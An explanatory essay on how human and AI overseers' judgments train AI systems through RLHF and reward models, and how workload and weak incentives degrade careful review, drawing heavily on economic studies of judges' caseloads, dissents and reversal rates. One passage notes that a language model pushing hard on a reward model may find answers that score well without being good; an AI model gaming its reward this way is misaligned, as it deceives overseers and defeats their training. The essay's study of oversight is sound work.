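# What overseers optimize, and how workload distorts the evaluation of AI outputs

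## How does an overseer's judgment become something an AI system learns?

Developers shape AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents partly through people's judgments. The large language model at the core of such a system first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Even after practice at imitating good example answers, it can still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe responses. Developers therefore collect people's judgments of its outputs and train it to produce more of the kind they preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People also judge the system once it is in use, when someone has to approve or block the actions it proposes.

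An *overseer* is any person or system whose judgment decides whether a case or an AI output is accepted. Examples include people paid to score chatbot answers (*raters*), engineers who approve code, AI models that grade other models, judges and patent examiners. Overseers have their own deadlines, pay and targets, so someone who has to finish forty cases by Friday is trying both to judge well and to finish on time. Usually only the verdict reaches the training data. Researchers have measured the effects of this pressure much better in judges and patent examiners than in raters.

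### One comparison, from rater to model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

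According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a training set usually stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. It doesn't include the reason for the choice. A person who knew or looked up that Zuma left office in 2018 would have picked the second answer because it was right. A person who did neither might have picked it because it was longer and sounded careful, and the training set would store the same three items.

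Developers ask overseers to compare answers because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. They then use a large set of these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts which outputs overseers will prefer. Typically they take an existing language model and replace its final output layer with one that returns a single number. Training adjusts the whole model until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

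In the last stage the language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater needs to read these answers. The reward model stands in for the raters, and it is only an estimate, so a language model that pushes hard enough for a high score may find answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. In Liu, Shi and Sun's notation, slightly shortened, the goal is

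$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible answer, and $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ is the average score of its answers. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The penalty limits how much the model can exploit a flawed score, but it doesn't correct the score.

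Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a popular method, uses a mathematical shortcut to train the language model directly on raters' choices. The engineering is different, but the training still depends on the same choices.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons:

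$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,\,y_w)} + e^{r(x,\,y_l)}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The prompt is $x$, and the two answers are $y_w$, the winner, and $y_l$, the loser. The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", so the left side is the probability that a rater who sees this prompt picks $y_w$. The score of an answer to that prompt is $r(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly, so it has to be estimated by fitting. The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

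Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. Then $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65. Dividing 7.39 by their sum, 9.04, gives 0.82, so raters should choose the Ramaphosa answer about 82 times in 100. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the gap of 1.5. A reward score is therefore meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

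Fitting reverses this calculation. The developer starts with the raters' choices and finds the scores that make those choices most probable. If 82 of 100 raters picked Ramaphosa, the best estimate of the gap between the scores is about 1.5. When a pair has only one or a few choices, the reward model has to apply what it can from similar pairs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the "score" as standing for whatever aspects of the response the annotator, or other source of feedback, was using, so reading it as quality is too generous. If raters went by length, the score will partly reflect length. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* raises a more basic objection, that real preferences mostly violate the conditions that would justify a single number. They drift while people are labeling and depend on how the question is framed. They can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to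 C and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. The formula is still used because it is simple and works tolerably well, and it should probably be treated as a useful approximation.

### Who supplies the judgments in 2026

Paid generalists still do much of this work. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training text. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic says it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke the model into misbehaving). Google also uses contracted raters. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper report in which ten of them complained of ever tighter deadlines, among other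 things.

Above them is a growing layer of hired experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor and Surge that place lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists with AI developers, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. By October, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Many of these experts not only choose between answers but also write *rubrics*, scoring guides that list what a good answer to a given task must contain. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens this work to designing the bar exam for human lawyers. Other people or models then score answers against the rubric. Because the experts' judgment is set down before the scoring, a careless line in a rubric goes into every score computed from it,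 while a careless choice between two answers spoils only one label.

Ordinary users give feedback when they click a thumbs-up or pick one of two drafts, usually for free and while doing something else. People who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, allow or refuse specific actions, or accept or reject finished work. Their decisions take effect at once, whether or not a developer later trains on them.

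AI graders are the remaining large source. A developer can ask one model to compare or score another's outputs using a rubric or written principles, and feed the results into the same pipeline. These graders differ from task verifiers, which are programs that run a mechanical check, such as whether code passes its tests. Someone has to decide what a verifier tests, after which no one has to judge each output. Rater fatigue matters much less where good verifiers exist, but legal advice, medical explanation and most writing have no such check.

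### Bad judgments and their causes

*Careful review* means examining the substance closely enough to find the faults that matter. An overseer makes a *false approval* by accepting a case or output that careful review would have rejected, and a *false rejection* by rejecting one that careful review would have accepted. For example, approving a coding agent's change that fixes a bug but opens a security hole is a false approval, and refusing a sound change because it is long and unfamiliar is a false rejection. A rater who picks the worse of two answers makes both errors at once.

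The standard here is careful review rather than truth, because many comparisons have no true answer. Two raters can read the same pair of condolence letters attentively and disagree without either being mistaken. We can still ask whether each rater chose what they would have chosen after reading carefully.

Suppose a rater compares two answers about whether two drugs are safe to combine, and picks the one that is confident but wrong. Perhaps the rater had no medical training and *could not tell*, even with unlimited time. Perhaps the rater was a pharmacist who would have caught the error in ten minutes but *had no time to tell*, because the task allowed two. Or the pharmacist had the ten minutes but *had no reason to try*, because the pay was the same either way and nobody would check. The label is the same in all three cases, so it has the same effect on the reward model.

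Economists call the unchecked pharmacist's situation *moral hazard*, which arises when the person paying for effort cannot observe it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI ratings. In its model, the company wants accurate labels but cannot see how carefully anyone worked, and the rater, for whom careful work takes more effort, either judges a comparison carefully or answers at random. The paper names exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary sources of poor labels, without assuming bad intentions, and expects that unmonitored raters will start answering at random to save effort. Monitoring is hard because there is often no answer key, and because the finished AI model is trained on the combined work of many raters, so its performance reveals little about any one of them.

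Statistical treatments tend to combine all of this into a single number. A common refinement of the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the score gap by a reliability parameter, $\beta$, for each rater. With the gap of 1.5 from before, a rater with $\beta = 1$ picks the better answer 82 percent of the time, one with $\beta = 0.2$ about 57 percent, and one with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random. The parameter is useful for deciding whose labels to trust, but it cannot show why a rater has a low $\beta$. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the basic version also treats a person as equally reliable on every kind of prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite reports of noise above 20 percent in many preference datasets. That figure doesn't separate the effects of ignorance, hurry and indifference, and some of the noise may be honest disagreement.

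The distinction matters because each cause has a different remedy. Extra time won't help a rater who lacks the knowledge, and a bonus for accuracy won't help one who is already working as hard as they can. Researchers can separate the causes by changing one condition and holding the others fixed, for example by giving the same raters more minutes at the same total pay per task and counting the errors again. Outside an experiment, the conditions rarely change one at a time. A rater who earns a fixed sum per task may be allowed as long as they like, but each extra minute lowers their hourly wage. That rater has both a shortage of time and a lack of incentive, and much of the real-world evidence mixes the two causes in this way.

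### Why courts make a useful comparison

AI ratings are hard to study from outside because the people who write rubrics often work under non-disclosure agreements, and companies seldom publish who judged what, how fast, or whether a second reader agreed. Courts, by contrast, have kept records of a very large number of cases, usually with the judge's name and the dates. Many courts also assign at least some of their cases to the available judges by lot or by rotation. If court managers gave the hardest cases to the best judges, those judges might look worse than their colleagues in a raw comparison. When courts assign cases by chance, judges in the same court receive similar mixes of cases, so a lasting difference in results more likely comes from the judge or the judge's workload.

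Courts also have a second review built in. The terms for it are few, and the definitions here follow U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms*, which describes the American federal system:

- A *docket* is the log of everything that has happened in a case. Lawyers and researchers also use the word loosely for all the cases waiting before a judge.
- An *appeal* is a losing party's request that a higher court examine whether the decision was correct. If the higher court agrees with the decision, it *affirms* it.
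- A *reversal* sets the lower court's decision aside.
- A *remand* sends the case back to the lower court for further proceedings, and often accompanies a reversal.
- *Summary judgment* is a decision without a trial, which a judge may grant when the facts are not in dispute and the law entitles one side to win.

Reversals are the closest thing courts have to a record of mistakes, and AI ratings have no equally public counterpart. Reversals are an imperfect measure, partly because only losing parties appeal, and many do not because an appeal costs money and may fail. Higher courts decide some questions afresh, but on others they defer to the trial judge and let doubtful rulings stand. Appellate judges also have full dockets and may hurry their reviews, so a low reversal rate can result from either careful trial judges or inattentive appellate judges.

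Judges also differ from raters in job security and scrutiny. Many American federal judges hold office for life, so slowness is unlikely to cost them the job, and they often explain their rulings in writing, which lawyers on each side check for errors. A rater usually works alone, leaves a click or a short comment, and can lose the work without notice. If a heavy caseload changes what judges decide, a heavy task queue probably affects raters too, and the effect could well be larger. This is an inference that court data cannot confirm.

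## What does a reviewer maximize when nobody can see the effort?

An employer who wants careful work can usually pay for it, promote people for it, or fire those who don't deliver it. None of this works well on federal judges in the United States, who have life tenure, a salary that cannot fall, no bonuses and little prospect of promotion (Cameron and Kornhauser, *What Do Judges Want?*, 2023). Nobody sees how long a judge thought about a case, either. Judges are therefore a useful extreme example, because whatever care they take is mostly for reasons other than pay.

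### Posner's ordinary judge

The best-known attempt to treat such a person as an ordinary economic agent is Posner (1993), *What Do Judges and Justices Maximize?: The Same Thing Everybody Else Does*. Richard Posner, who was himself a federal appeals judge, writes about ordinary appellate judges, who decide appeals together, usually in panels of three. He leaves the famous exceptions aside.

Economists use *utility* as a score for how far people get what they want. In Posner's model a judge's utility depends mainly on three things:

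$$U = U(\text{income},\ \text{leisure},\ \text{voting})$$

Income hardly matters to judges from day to day, because their salary is the same however hard they work. Leisure matters a good deal, since time spent on a case is taken from other things. The third, more unusual term is the pleasure Posner thinks judges take in deciding cases. He likens it to voting in an election that one ballot will almost never settle, or taking sides while watching a play.

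Voting is also quick. Reading the record, checking the law and writing an opinion are hard work, so a judge with these preferences will keep voting but put less effort into the rest. Following precedent is one way to do that, because somebody else has already done the thinking. Decades earlier, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had listed "laziness as to the reworking of a problem once solved" among the habits behind precedent.

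A reviewer can also go along with colleagues. Suppose one judge on a three-judge panel feels strongly about a case and a second leans mildly the other way. The second judge gives up little by joining the first, avoids an argument, and can hope for the same courtesy next time. The recorded vote differs from what that judge believed, so anyone who later treats the three votes as independent judgments will misjudge how much the judges agreed.

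### Dissents as a test of effort aversion

*Effort aversion* is the tendency to avoid work that is burdensome and brings the worker little reward. It is hard to test because effort can't be observed directly, so Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, looked for work that judges can skip without anyone complaining. The best example is the dissent, an opinion explaining why the majority is wrong. Judges have to write the majority opinions they are assigned, but they don't have to write dissents. If they didn't mind effort, they would dissent whenever they disagreed, but if they do mind it, they should dissent less when they are busy.

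The main tests come from *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, a 2011 article by Epstein, Landes and Posner that preceded the book. They first asked whether a dissent is worth the trouble. Only 80 of the 1,025 published appeals opinions they sampled from 1989 to 1991 drew a dissent. Majority opinions were about 1,380 words longer when there was a dissent, presumably because the author had to answer the criticism, and colleagues may resent that. The dissenter's own circuit never cited 72 of the 80 dissents, while it cited the majority opinions in the same cases an average of 13 times. The one real benefit was a better chance of a Supreme Court hearing. The Court took 9.0 percent of the cases with a dissent and 1.7 percent of those without.

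They then compared the twelve regional appeals courts, called circuits, from 1990 to 2006. A 10 percent heavier caseload per judge was associated with about 7 percent fewer dissents. Since the average dissent rate was 2.8 percent, that is a drop from about 28 dissents per thousand cases to 26. Between 1990–1992 and 2005–2007, the number of cases per active judge rose from 155 to 205 a year, and the dissent rate fell from 3.4 to 2.4 percent. By the article's estimate, the extra cases would have lowered the rate only to about 2.8 percent, so something else also contributed to the decline.

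The Supreme Court fits the pattern too. A justice writes 8 to 10 majority opinions a year, compared with an average of 54 for an appeals judge, and about 60 percent of the Court's cases have a dissent. Epstein and colleagues calculate that having nine judges instead of three should only about double the dissent rate, but the Court's rate is about seven times the rate in published appeals decisions. This comparison is weakened by the Court's freedom to choose its cases, because it chooses hard ones. The trend within the Court is better evidence. From 1953 to 2008, a 10 percent lighter load of argued cases was associated with about 3.3 percent more dissenting opinions.

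Caseload may be a proxy for something else, such as how easy the cases are. A circuit that receives many hopeless appeals will have many cases per judge and few dissents, because the judges have little to disagree about. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they counted cases without adjusting for difficulty.

### Is it effort, or manners?

A judge may also keep quiet to stay on good terms with colleagues. This explanation partly overlaps with effort aversion, which Epstein and colleagues define in the 2013 book to include a reluctance to quarrel as well as a reluctance to work too hard. The two motives are also hard to separate. A dissent annoys the majority more when the majority is already overworked, so a heavier caseload should discourage dissents for both reasons.

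Some of the evidence does suggest that judges withhold dissents to stay on good terms with their colleagues. Judges in a small circuit sit together more often, so they have more to lose from a feud, and a circuit with 10 percent more judges had about 6.5 percent more dissents. The division of the Fifth Circuit in the early 1980s looks at first like an ideal test. The circuit had 25 judges before the split and 13 afterwards, and its dissent rate fell from 3.6 percent in 1971–1982 to 1.7 percent in 1983–2007.

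But ten of those 25 judges were appointed only in 1980. For most of the earlier period the court had about 15 judges, hardly more than the 13 it ended up with. Caseload per judge had risen sharply, and when Epstein and colleagues put caseload and the number of judges into one equation, only caseload mattered. This is suggestive, but the equation had no other variables, so its estimate for caseload would include the effects of anything else that changed steadily over those 37 years.

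*Estimating the Effect of Leisure on Judicial Performance* (Clark, Engst and Staton, 2018) uses the annual American college basketball tournament to separate the effect of leisure from the influence of colleagues. Federal appeals judges whose former college is playing have a distraction unrelated to their cases or panels. The study compared changes in their work with changes in other judges' work. The judges whose college was playing drafted opinions more slowly, and the quality of their opinions fell. This is probably the cleanest evidence here that the pull of leisure by itself affects judicial work.

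We can't tell from the dissent rate alone how much disagreement goes unrecorded. A hypothetical circuit has twelve judges, seven appointed by presidents of one party and five by presidents of the other. If a judge who sits with two from the other party disagrees with them in 40 percent of cases and dissents in a quarter of those, the circuit will have about 8 dissents per 100 cases. It will have the same number if that judge disagrees in 20 percent of cases and dissents in half of those.

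The legal scholar Joshua Fischman built a model to estimate how often judges suppress a dissent, using immigration appeals in the Ninth Circuit. *Rational choice attitudinalism?* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2015) reports his estimates that at least one judge did so in about 45 percent of cases and two judges did so in about 8 percent. The second figure would mean that in those cases two of the three judges signed a result they did not favor. Cameron and Kornhauser take these figures as a sign that concern for effort has a powerful effect. That seems a bit quick, since judges who wanted to keep the peace with their colleagues would also suppress dissents.

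This difference matters for AI oversight, though the following application is an inference. A rater who works alone at home has no colleagues to please, so only the reluctance to work applies. An engineer who reviews a teammate's AI-written code has both motives, and may approve a change partly to avoid being unfriendly.

### Judges who want to be right

Epstein and colleagues argue that lawyers and political scientists have both tended to treat a judge's vote as if it took no effort. Many in both fields would say that judges care mainly about something else, which is applying the law correctly on the traditional legal view and getting the policies they like on the view that long dominated political science. But if judges can save work by not dissenting, a unanimous decision doesn't necessarily mean that the law was clear, and it can come from a court whose members disagree about policy.

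Cameron and Kornhauser make a more damaging complaint in their 2015 review of the book. Its utility function includes job satisfaction, outside recognition, salary, other income, leisure and a catch-all "other" category, but Epstein, Landes and Posner give no formula for how a judge trades one against another and don't explain how a vote or an opinion produces satisfaction. With so many terms and no weights, the function can fit almost any behavior. The reviewers grant that effort aversion leads naturally to the dissent tests, but they say that this step relies on common sense rather than a real model.

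They also mention explanations in which judges behave rather well. Judges talk to each other and sometimes change their minds. In one model they cite, the justices have no ideological aims. They all try to get the answer right, and they disagree because their information and skill differ. Going along could be sensible in a court like that, because when two experienced colleagues see the case differently, their disagreement is evidence that you've missed something.

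Their own proposal, in the 2023 paper, starts from the case on the judge's desk. They reject the idea of a judge who works out the social consequences of every rule and then decides accordingly (they call this figure Judge Zeus). They prefer a "judicial worker" who wants to dispose of each case correctly by her own lights. One simple version is

$$u = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the decision is correct} \\ -\,|x-y| & \text{if it is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

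Here $x$ is where the case lies on some scale and $y$ is where the judge would draw the line. Say the cases are about speeding and the judge thinks drivers should be liable above 70 miles per hour. This judge loses 30 units of utility by letting off someone who drove at 100, but only 1 by letting off someone who drove at 71. Judges with different politics can have different values of $y$, so the formula also allows for policy preferences.

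The model can include leisure again. Cameron and Kornhauser say that a judge's dislike of effort is easy to add, provided the theorist states what the effort produces. A judge who reads the record, for instance, learns where $x$ is. So even a conscientious judge of this kind will not study every case equally. Further study is most useful when a first look leaves a real chance of a large mistake, and a judge who is confident that any error would be small can reasonably stop early.

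The two accounts are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Both allow that judges can find judging satisfying and effort a burden, and they differ mainly on how large the satisfaction and the burden are. One way to find out is to give judges some spare time and see how they use it. Judges who mostly want leisure will take the time off. Those who want to clear the backlog will write more opinions, and those who care about quality will write better ones.

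Ash and MacLeod (2015), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, did something close to this with the supreme courts of all fifty states, using data on all 1,636 judges who sat on them between 1947 and 1994. Over that period some states created a lower appeals court that took over part of the work, some weakened the electoral demands on their judges, and some raised salaries. When judges had less time pressure for any of these reasons, they wrote better-researched opinions, which other judges cited more often. Ash and MacLeod conclude that at the margin judges prefer quality to quantity. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but it's hard to see why judges who only wanted to avoid effort would do more research when they had less time pressure.

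Ash and MacLeod also found, perhaps more surprisingly, that judges performed worse when they were up for election, even though an election is a kind of performance review. They think campaigning takes time away from the work. The effects were strongest where judges had more freedom to choose their cases. Raters seldom choose what they rate, so less of this inner motivation may carry over to them, though this is again an inference.

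What reviewers maximize also depends on who takes the job, and a system can lose its most careful people before they start. Yu and Ash (2023) model lawyers deciding whether to run for judicial office. Those who most enjoy legal work would put in the most effort as judges, but they are also the most reluctant to leave their practice and campaign.

Inner motivation isn't always a desire to be accurate, either. The economist Andrei Shleifer wrote to the 2013 book's three authors that when incentives are this weak, "just about anything can move these judges". A judge might favor the government, want press attention, or be "pro-dog or anti-dog".

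### When does careful review pay?

We can combine these motives in a small calculation. Suppose an overseer can either approve an item unread, which takes no effort, or review it carefully, which takes effort $c$. Approving unread is a *shortcut*, a rule that settles a case without examining its substance.

A share $d$ of the items are faulty, so each unread approval has a probability $d$ of being a false approval. With probability $q$ someone later discovers the missed fault, and the overseer then pays a penalty $L$. There is also the overseer's own concern for being right, $v$, which is how much (in dollars) it bothers them to have let a fault through, whether or not anyone finds out. The expected cost of approving unread is therefore $d(qL + v)$. If careful review always catches the fault, it pays only when

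$$d\,(qL + v) > c$$

In an example with purely illustrative numbers, careful review takes ten extra minutes that the overseer could spend on work paying $20 an hour, so $c$ is about $3.33. One item in ten is faulty, the chance of discovery is 5 percent, and the penalty is $50. If the overseer doesn't personally care about being right, approving an item unread has an expected cost of 0.10 × 0.05 × $50, or 25 cents. Careful review therefore costs about thirteen times as much as it saves. The table changes one condition at a time and holds the others fixed.

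| Condition | In the example | Level at which careful review starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery | 5% | about 67% |
| Penalty | $50 | about $667 |
| Time careful review takes | 10 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Overseer's own concern | $0 | about $31 per missed fault |
| Share of faulty items | 10% | none: even at 100%, the expected penalty is only $2.50 |

The last row looks odd at first because an overseer in this position would approve every item unread, even knowing that all of them were faulty.

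The organization that employs the overseer faces different payoffs. If each false approval costs it $1,000, ten minutes of reading prevents an expected loss of $100. The organization would pay $3.33 for that reading, but it has a moral hazard problem because it cannot see whether the overseer read the output or just approved it.

Workload enters the rule through $c$. A reviewer who earns an hourly wage and has no quota loses no income by reading slowly, so $c$ is only the tedium. If the same reviewer has to finish a fixed number of items by the end of the day, ten minutes spent on one item must come out of the time for the others or out of the evening, so $c$ goes up even though the reviewer's character hasn't changed.

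If careful review catches only a share $s$ of the faults, the condition becomes $s\,d\,(qL+v) > c$. A rater who knows no medicine has an $s$ close to zero on questions of drug safety, so no realistic penalty will make careful reading worthwhile for them. For a pharmacist, the obstacle is a high $c$ when they are hurried and a low $q$ when nobody checks their work.

For a life-tenured judge, $L$ is small in money terms because a reversal doesn't reduce their salary. The judge's effort then depends almost entirely on $v$, and the state supreme court evidence suggests that $v$ is well above zero for many judges. It would be unwise to assume the same about a rater who will never learn what happened to the label.

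The formula, rather than any measurement, implies that the reward for checking AI systems falls as they improve, because $d$ falls. If only 1 percent of the items in the example were faulty, the overseer's own concern would have to be worth about $331 per missed fault for careful review to be worthwhile. The remaining faults might be more serious, which would raise $L$ and $v$, but there is no reason to expect that increase to cancel out the fall in $d$.

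The rule assumes that approving an item is easier than rejecting it. Where rejecting is easier, the same reasoning applies to sound items that an overseer wrongly rejects.

### Paying for speed when nobody can see quality

An organization that can count finished cases but can't observe care may get less care if it rewards the count. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in a 1991 paper on "multitask" work. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some easy to measure and some not. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the others. For example, a bonus for test scores encourages teachers to neglect material that isn't on the test. A flat wage can therefore be better, even when part of the job can be measured precisely at no cost.

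*Nudges for Judges* (Petkun, 2021) adapts the idea to federal trial judges. The judge chooses how much of two kinds of effort to make. The first, $a_1$, moves a case along, such as holding a conference before trial. The second, $a_2$, makes the process fairer, such as allowing the parties more time to gather evidence. Congress and the court system can easily see how long a case took, but they can find out whether the process was fair only if somebody appeals, and appeals are expensive and can also be decided wrongly.

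The chance of promotion therefore depends on speed alone, and a number $b$ measures how strongly. Anything that makes slowness more embarrassing raises $b$, including the public lists of overdue motions that American courts issue twice a year. The judge bears a personal cost $c(a_1,a_2)$ for the two efforts together and chooses them so that

$$b = \frac{\partial c}{\partial a_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial a_2} = 0$$

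The first condition means that the judge speeds up until the added burden of going faster equals the added reward. The second means that the judge works on fairness only until it becomes a burden, because there is no outside reward for it. If this work were a burden from the first minute, the judge would do none of it. Petkun assumes that a little of it is no burden, and this assumption plays much the same role as $v$ in the rule above.

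He then assumes that the two efforts are *substitutes*, meaning that more of one raises the marginal cost of the other ($\partial^2 c/\partial a_1 \partial a_2 > 0$). So when $b$ rises, $a_1$ goes up and $a_2$ goes down.

A made-up cost function shows the size of effect that is possible:

$$c(a_1,a_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_1a_2 - a_2$$

The two squared terms make each kind of effort more tiring as it increases. The third term makes the efforts compete, and the last one gives the judge some pleasure in being fair. Solving the two conditions for a few values of $b$ gives:

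| Reward for speed, $b$ | Effort on speed, $a_1$ | Effort on fairness, $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 0 |

The judge has the same taste for fairness in every row, and only the reward for speed changes. By the last row, the taste for fairness no longer has any effect on the work.

Without the third term, effort on fairness would stay at 1 however large $b$ became. The argument therefore depends on speed and quality competing, which they don't always do. A judge who masters the file on the first reading may decide both faster and better than one who keeps putting it down and starting again. If the two kinds of effort complement each other in this way, rewarding speed raises quality too. Petkun thinks competition is the reasonable assumption for judges, since many things that make a case fairer also make it longer.

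He also considers judges who procrastinate. In this second model, a judge can work on a ruling in two periods and always finds today's effort more painful than tomorrow's. A large enough penalty for missing the deadline makes the judge finish in the first period. But nobody can improve the ruling once it is out, and the total effort is either the same as without the penalty or lower.

We can again only infer whether speed and care compete for people who rate AI outputs. A rater who already knows the subject may be both fast and accurate. But most of the job is reading, and a fixed fee per comparison discourages it, so Petkun's assumption looks at least as safe for raters as it does for judges.

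## Do overloaded courts review less carefully?

In 1950 the average US federal appeals judge had 73 appeals to review. By 2014 the figure was 329, according to Levy (2014). If careful reading takes effort, judges with that many cases ought to miss more errors, and some judges suspected that they did. In the late 1980s John Gibbons, a federal appeals judge, noticed that reversal rates had been falling while caseloads grew. He wondered whether his colleagues were keeping up by deferring more to the trial judges they were supposed to supervise.

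Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, pointed out that the long-run trend can't confirm this suspicion, because the kinds of cases people appeal also change over the decades. Prisoners, for example, began to appeal far more of their lawsuits. If many of those appeals were weak, the reversal rate would have dropped even in a court with unlimited time. A proper test needs a court whose workload jumps while the cases under study stay much the same.

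### The immigration surge

In February 2002 the US Attorney General, John Ashcroft, promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, a body inside the Justice Department. The next month the board began letting single members uphold deportation orders in most of its cases, without giving reasons. Its output doubled almost at once, and more of the people who lost appealed to the federal courts. About three quarters of them had first appeared before immigration judges in two circuits, the Second (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) and the Ninth (California and the rest of the far West). Caseloads rose by more than 40 percent in those two circuits but changed little in the others.

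Huang studied civil appeals from the federal trial courts, such as contract, employment and copyright disputes, rather than the immigration cases themselves. Immigration appeals skip the trial courts, so the surge could hardly have changed the civil cases before they were appealed. It could affect them mainly by taking up the time of appeals judges and their staff. He excluded criminal cases and prisoners' suits because changes in federal law were affecting both at the time. Using data from October 1997 to September 2005, he measured how much more the circuits with the surge had changed than the other nine of the First through Eleventh Circuits.

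From 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit reversed about 10 percent of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13 percent, counting remands and partial reversals. Three years into the surge, both rates were about 4 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, a drop of close to two in five reversals in the Second Circuit and a little under a third in the Ninth. The rate in the comparison circuits stayed roughly flat. The reversal rate also fell, by 4 to 7 points, in cases where every party had a lawyer and the federal government wasn't involved, so it's unlikely that people representing themselves, or government lawyers distracted by immigration work, caused the drop.

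Huang also checked the result against an earlier episode. Between 1996 and early 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 seats fell vacant, and a hostile Senate left them unfilled. Reversals dropped as the judges left and rebounded after the Senate confirmed four replacements later in 1998. Politics can't easily explain both the drop and the rebound, because the court's balance shifted toward Democratic appointees both times. Four of the five departing judges were Republican appointees, and all the replacements were Democratic ones.

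An appeal can also end before a panel of judges considers it, because of a procedural defect or a settlement. Huang (2007), in *Measuring Judicial Discretion*, a preliminary draft on the same surge, counted these dismissals separately. After three years, the surge had raised the dismissal rate in the affected circuits by 6 to 7 percentage points and lowered the rate of reversals and remands by 4 to 7 points. Some of the drop in reversals presumably came from appeals that never reached a panel.

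We can roughly estimate how many. Suppose 50 of every 100 appeals normally reach a panel and the panels reverse 12 of them, or 24 percent. If the court dismisses another 6.5 appeals early, and these are as strong as the rest, it loses about 1.6 reversals (6.5 × 0.24). Early dismissal would then account for about two fifths of a 4-point fall. The share would be smaller if the court mostly dismissed weak appeals.

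The rest of the fall came from cases that panels decided, where reversals also became rarer. Huang could not separate settlements from other dismissals, and a settlement may give the appellant some of what a successful appeal would have.

### Is a court that reverses less a worse court?

An appeals court that upholds a faulty ruling makes a false approval. Reversals would fall if overloaded judges made more of these, but they would also fall if judges had become more cautious about overruling a colleague. Huang thinks such caution may be sensible. He quotes an appeals judge, Calvert Magruder, who wrote in 1958 that the main advantage appeals judges have over trial judges is "more time for reflection and study", an advantage they lose when their workload takes up that time.

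Suppose 15 of every 100 trial rulings are wrong, and an appeals judge with plenty of time correctly assesses 95 percent of both sound and faulty rulings. That judge makes 5 mistakes. Suppose a hurried judge correctly assesses only 80 percent of each. If the hurried judge acts on those assessments, 3 faulty rulings will stand and 17 sound ones will be overturned, for a total of 20 mistakes. Upholding all 100 rulings without reading them would produce only 15 mistakes.

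In this example, too little time makes review worse. A hurried judge can reduce errors by deferring more, but litigants are still worse off than they would be with an unhurried judge. Ordering an overloaded court to reverse more often could therefore add errors, while giving it more judges could remove some. To find out how close the example is to reality, someone would have to reread the rulings and decide which were wrong, because Huang's data contain only outcomes and broad case categories.

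### The dispute over the Second Circuit

Lavie (2016) studied the same surge in *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* and concluded that the two circuits coped differently. Judges in the Ninth Circuit dissented less, while the Second Circuit reversed fewer civil cases and took longer to decide. He argues that the Second Circuit was so attached to procedures such as offering oral argument in most cases that it let the quality of its decisions fall to save time, rather than cut those procedures.

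Huang and Lavie studied nearly the same cases over nearly the same years but got different results. Huang found a fall of about 4 points in both circuits. Lavie found a fall of 1.3 points in the Second Circuit and concluded that decision quality in the Ninth had held up. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Huang's figure is for a point three years into the surge, and an average over the whole surge would be smaller. But they disagree about whether the Ninth Circuit's review suffered at all, so we shouldn't put much weight on any exact figure.

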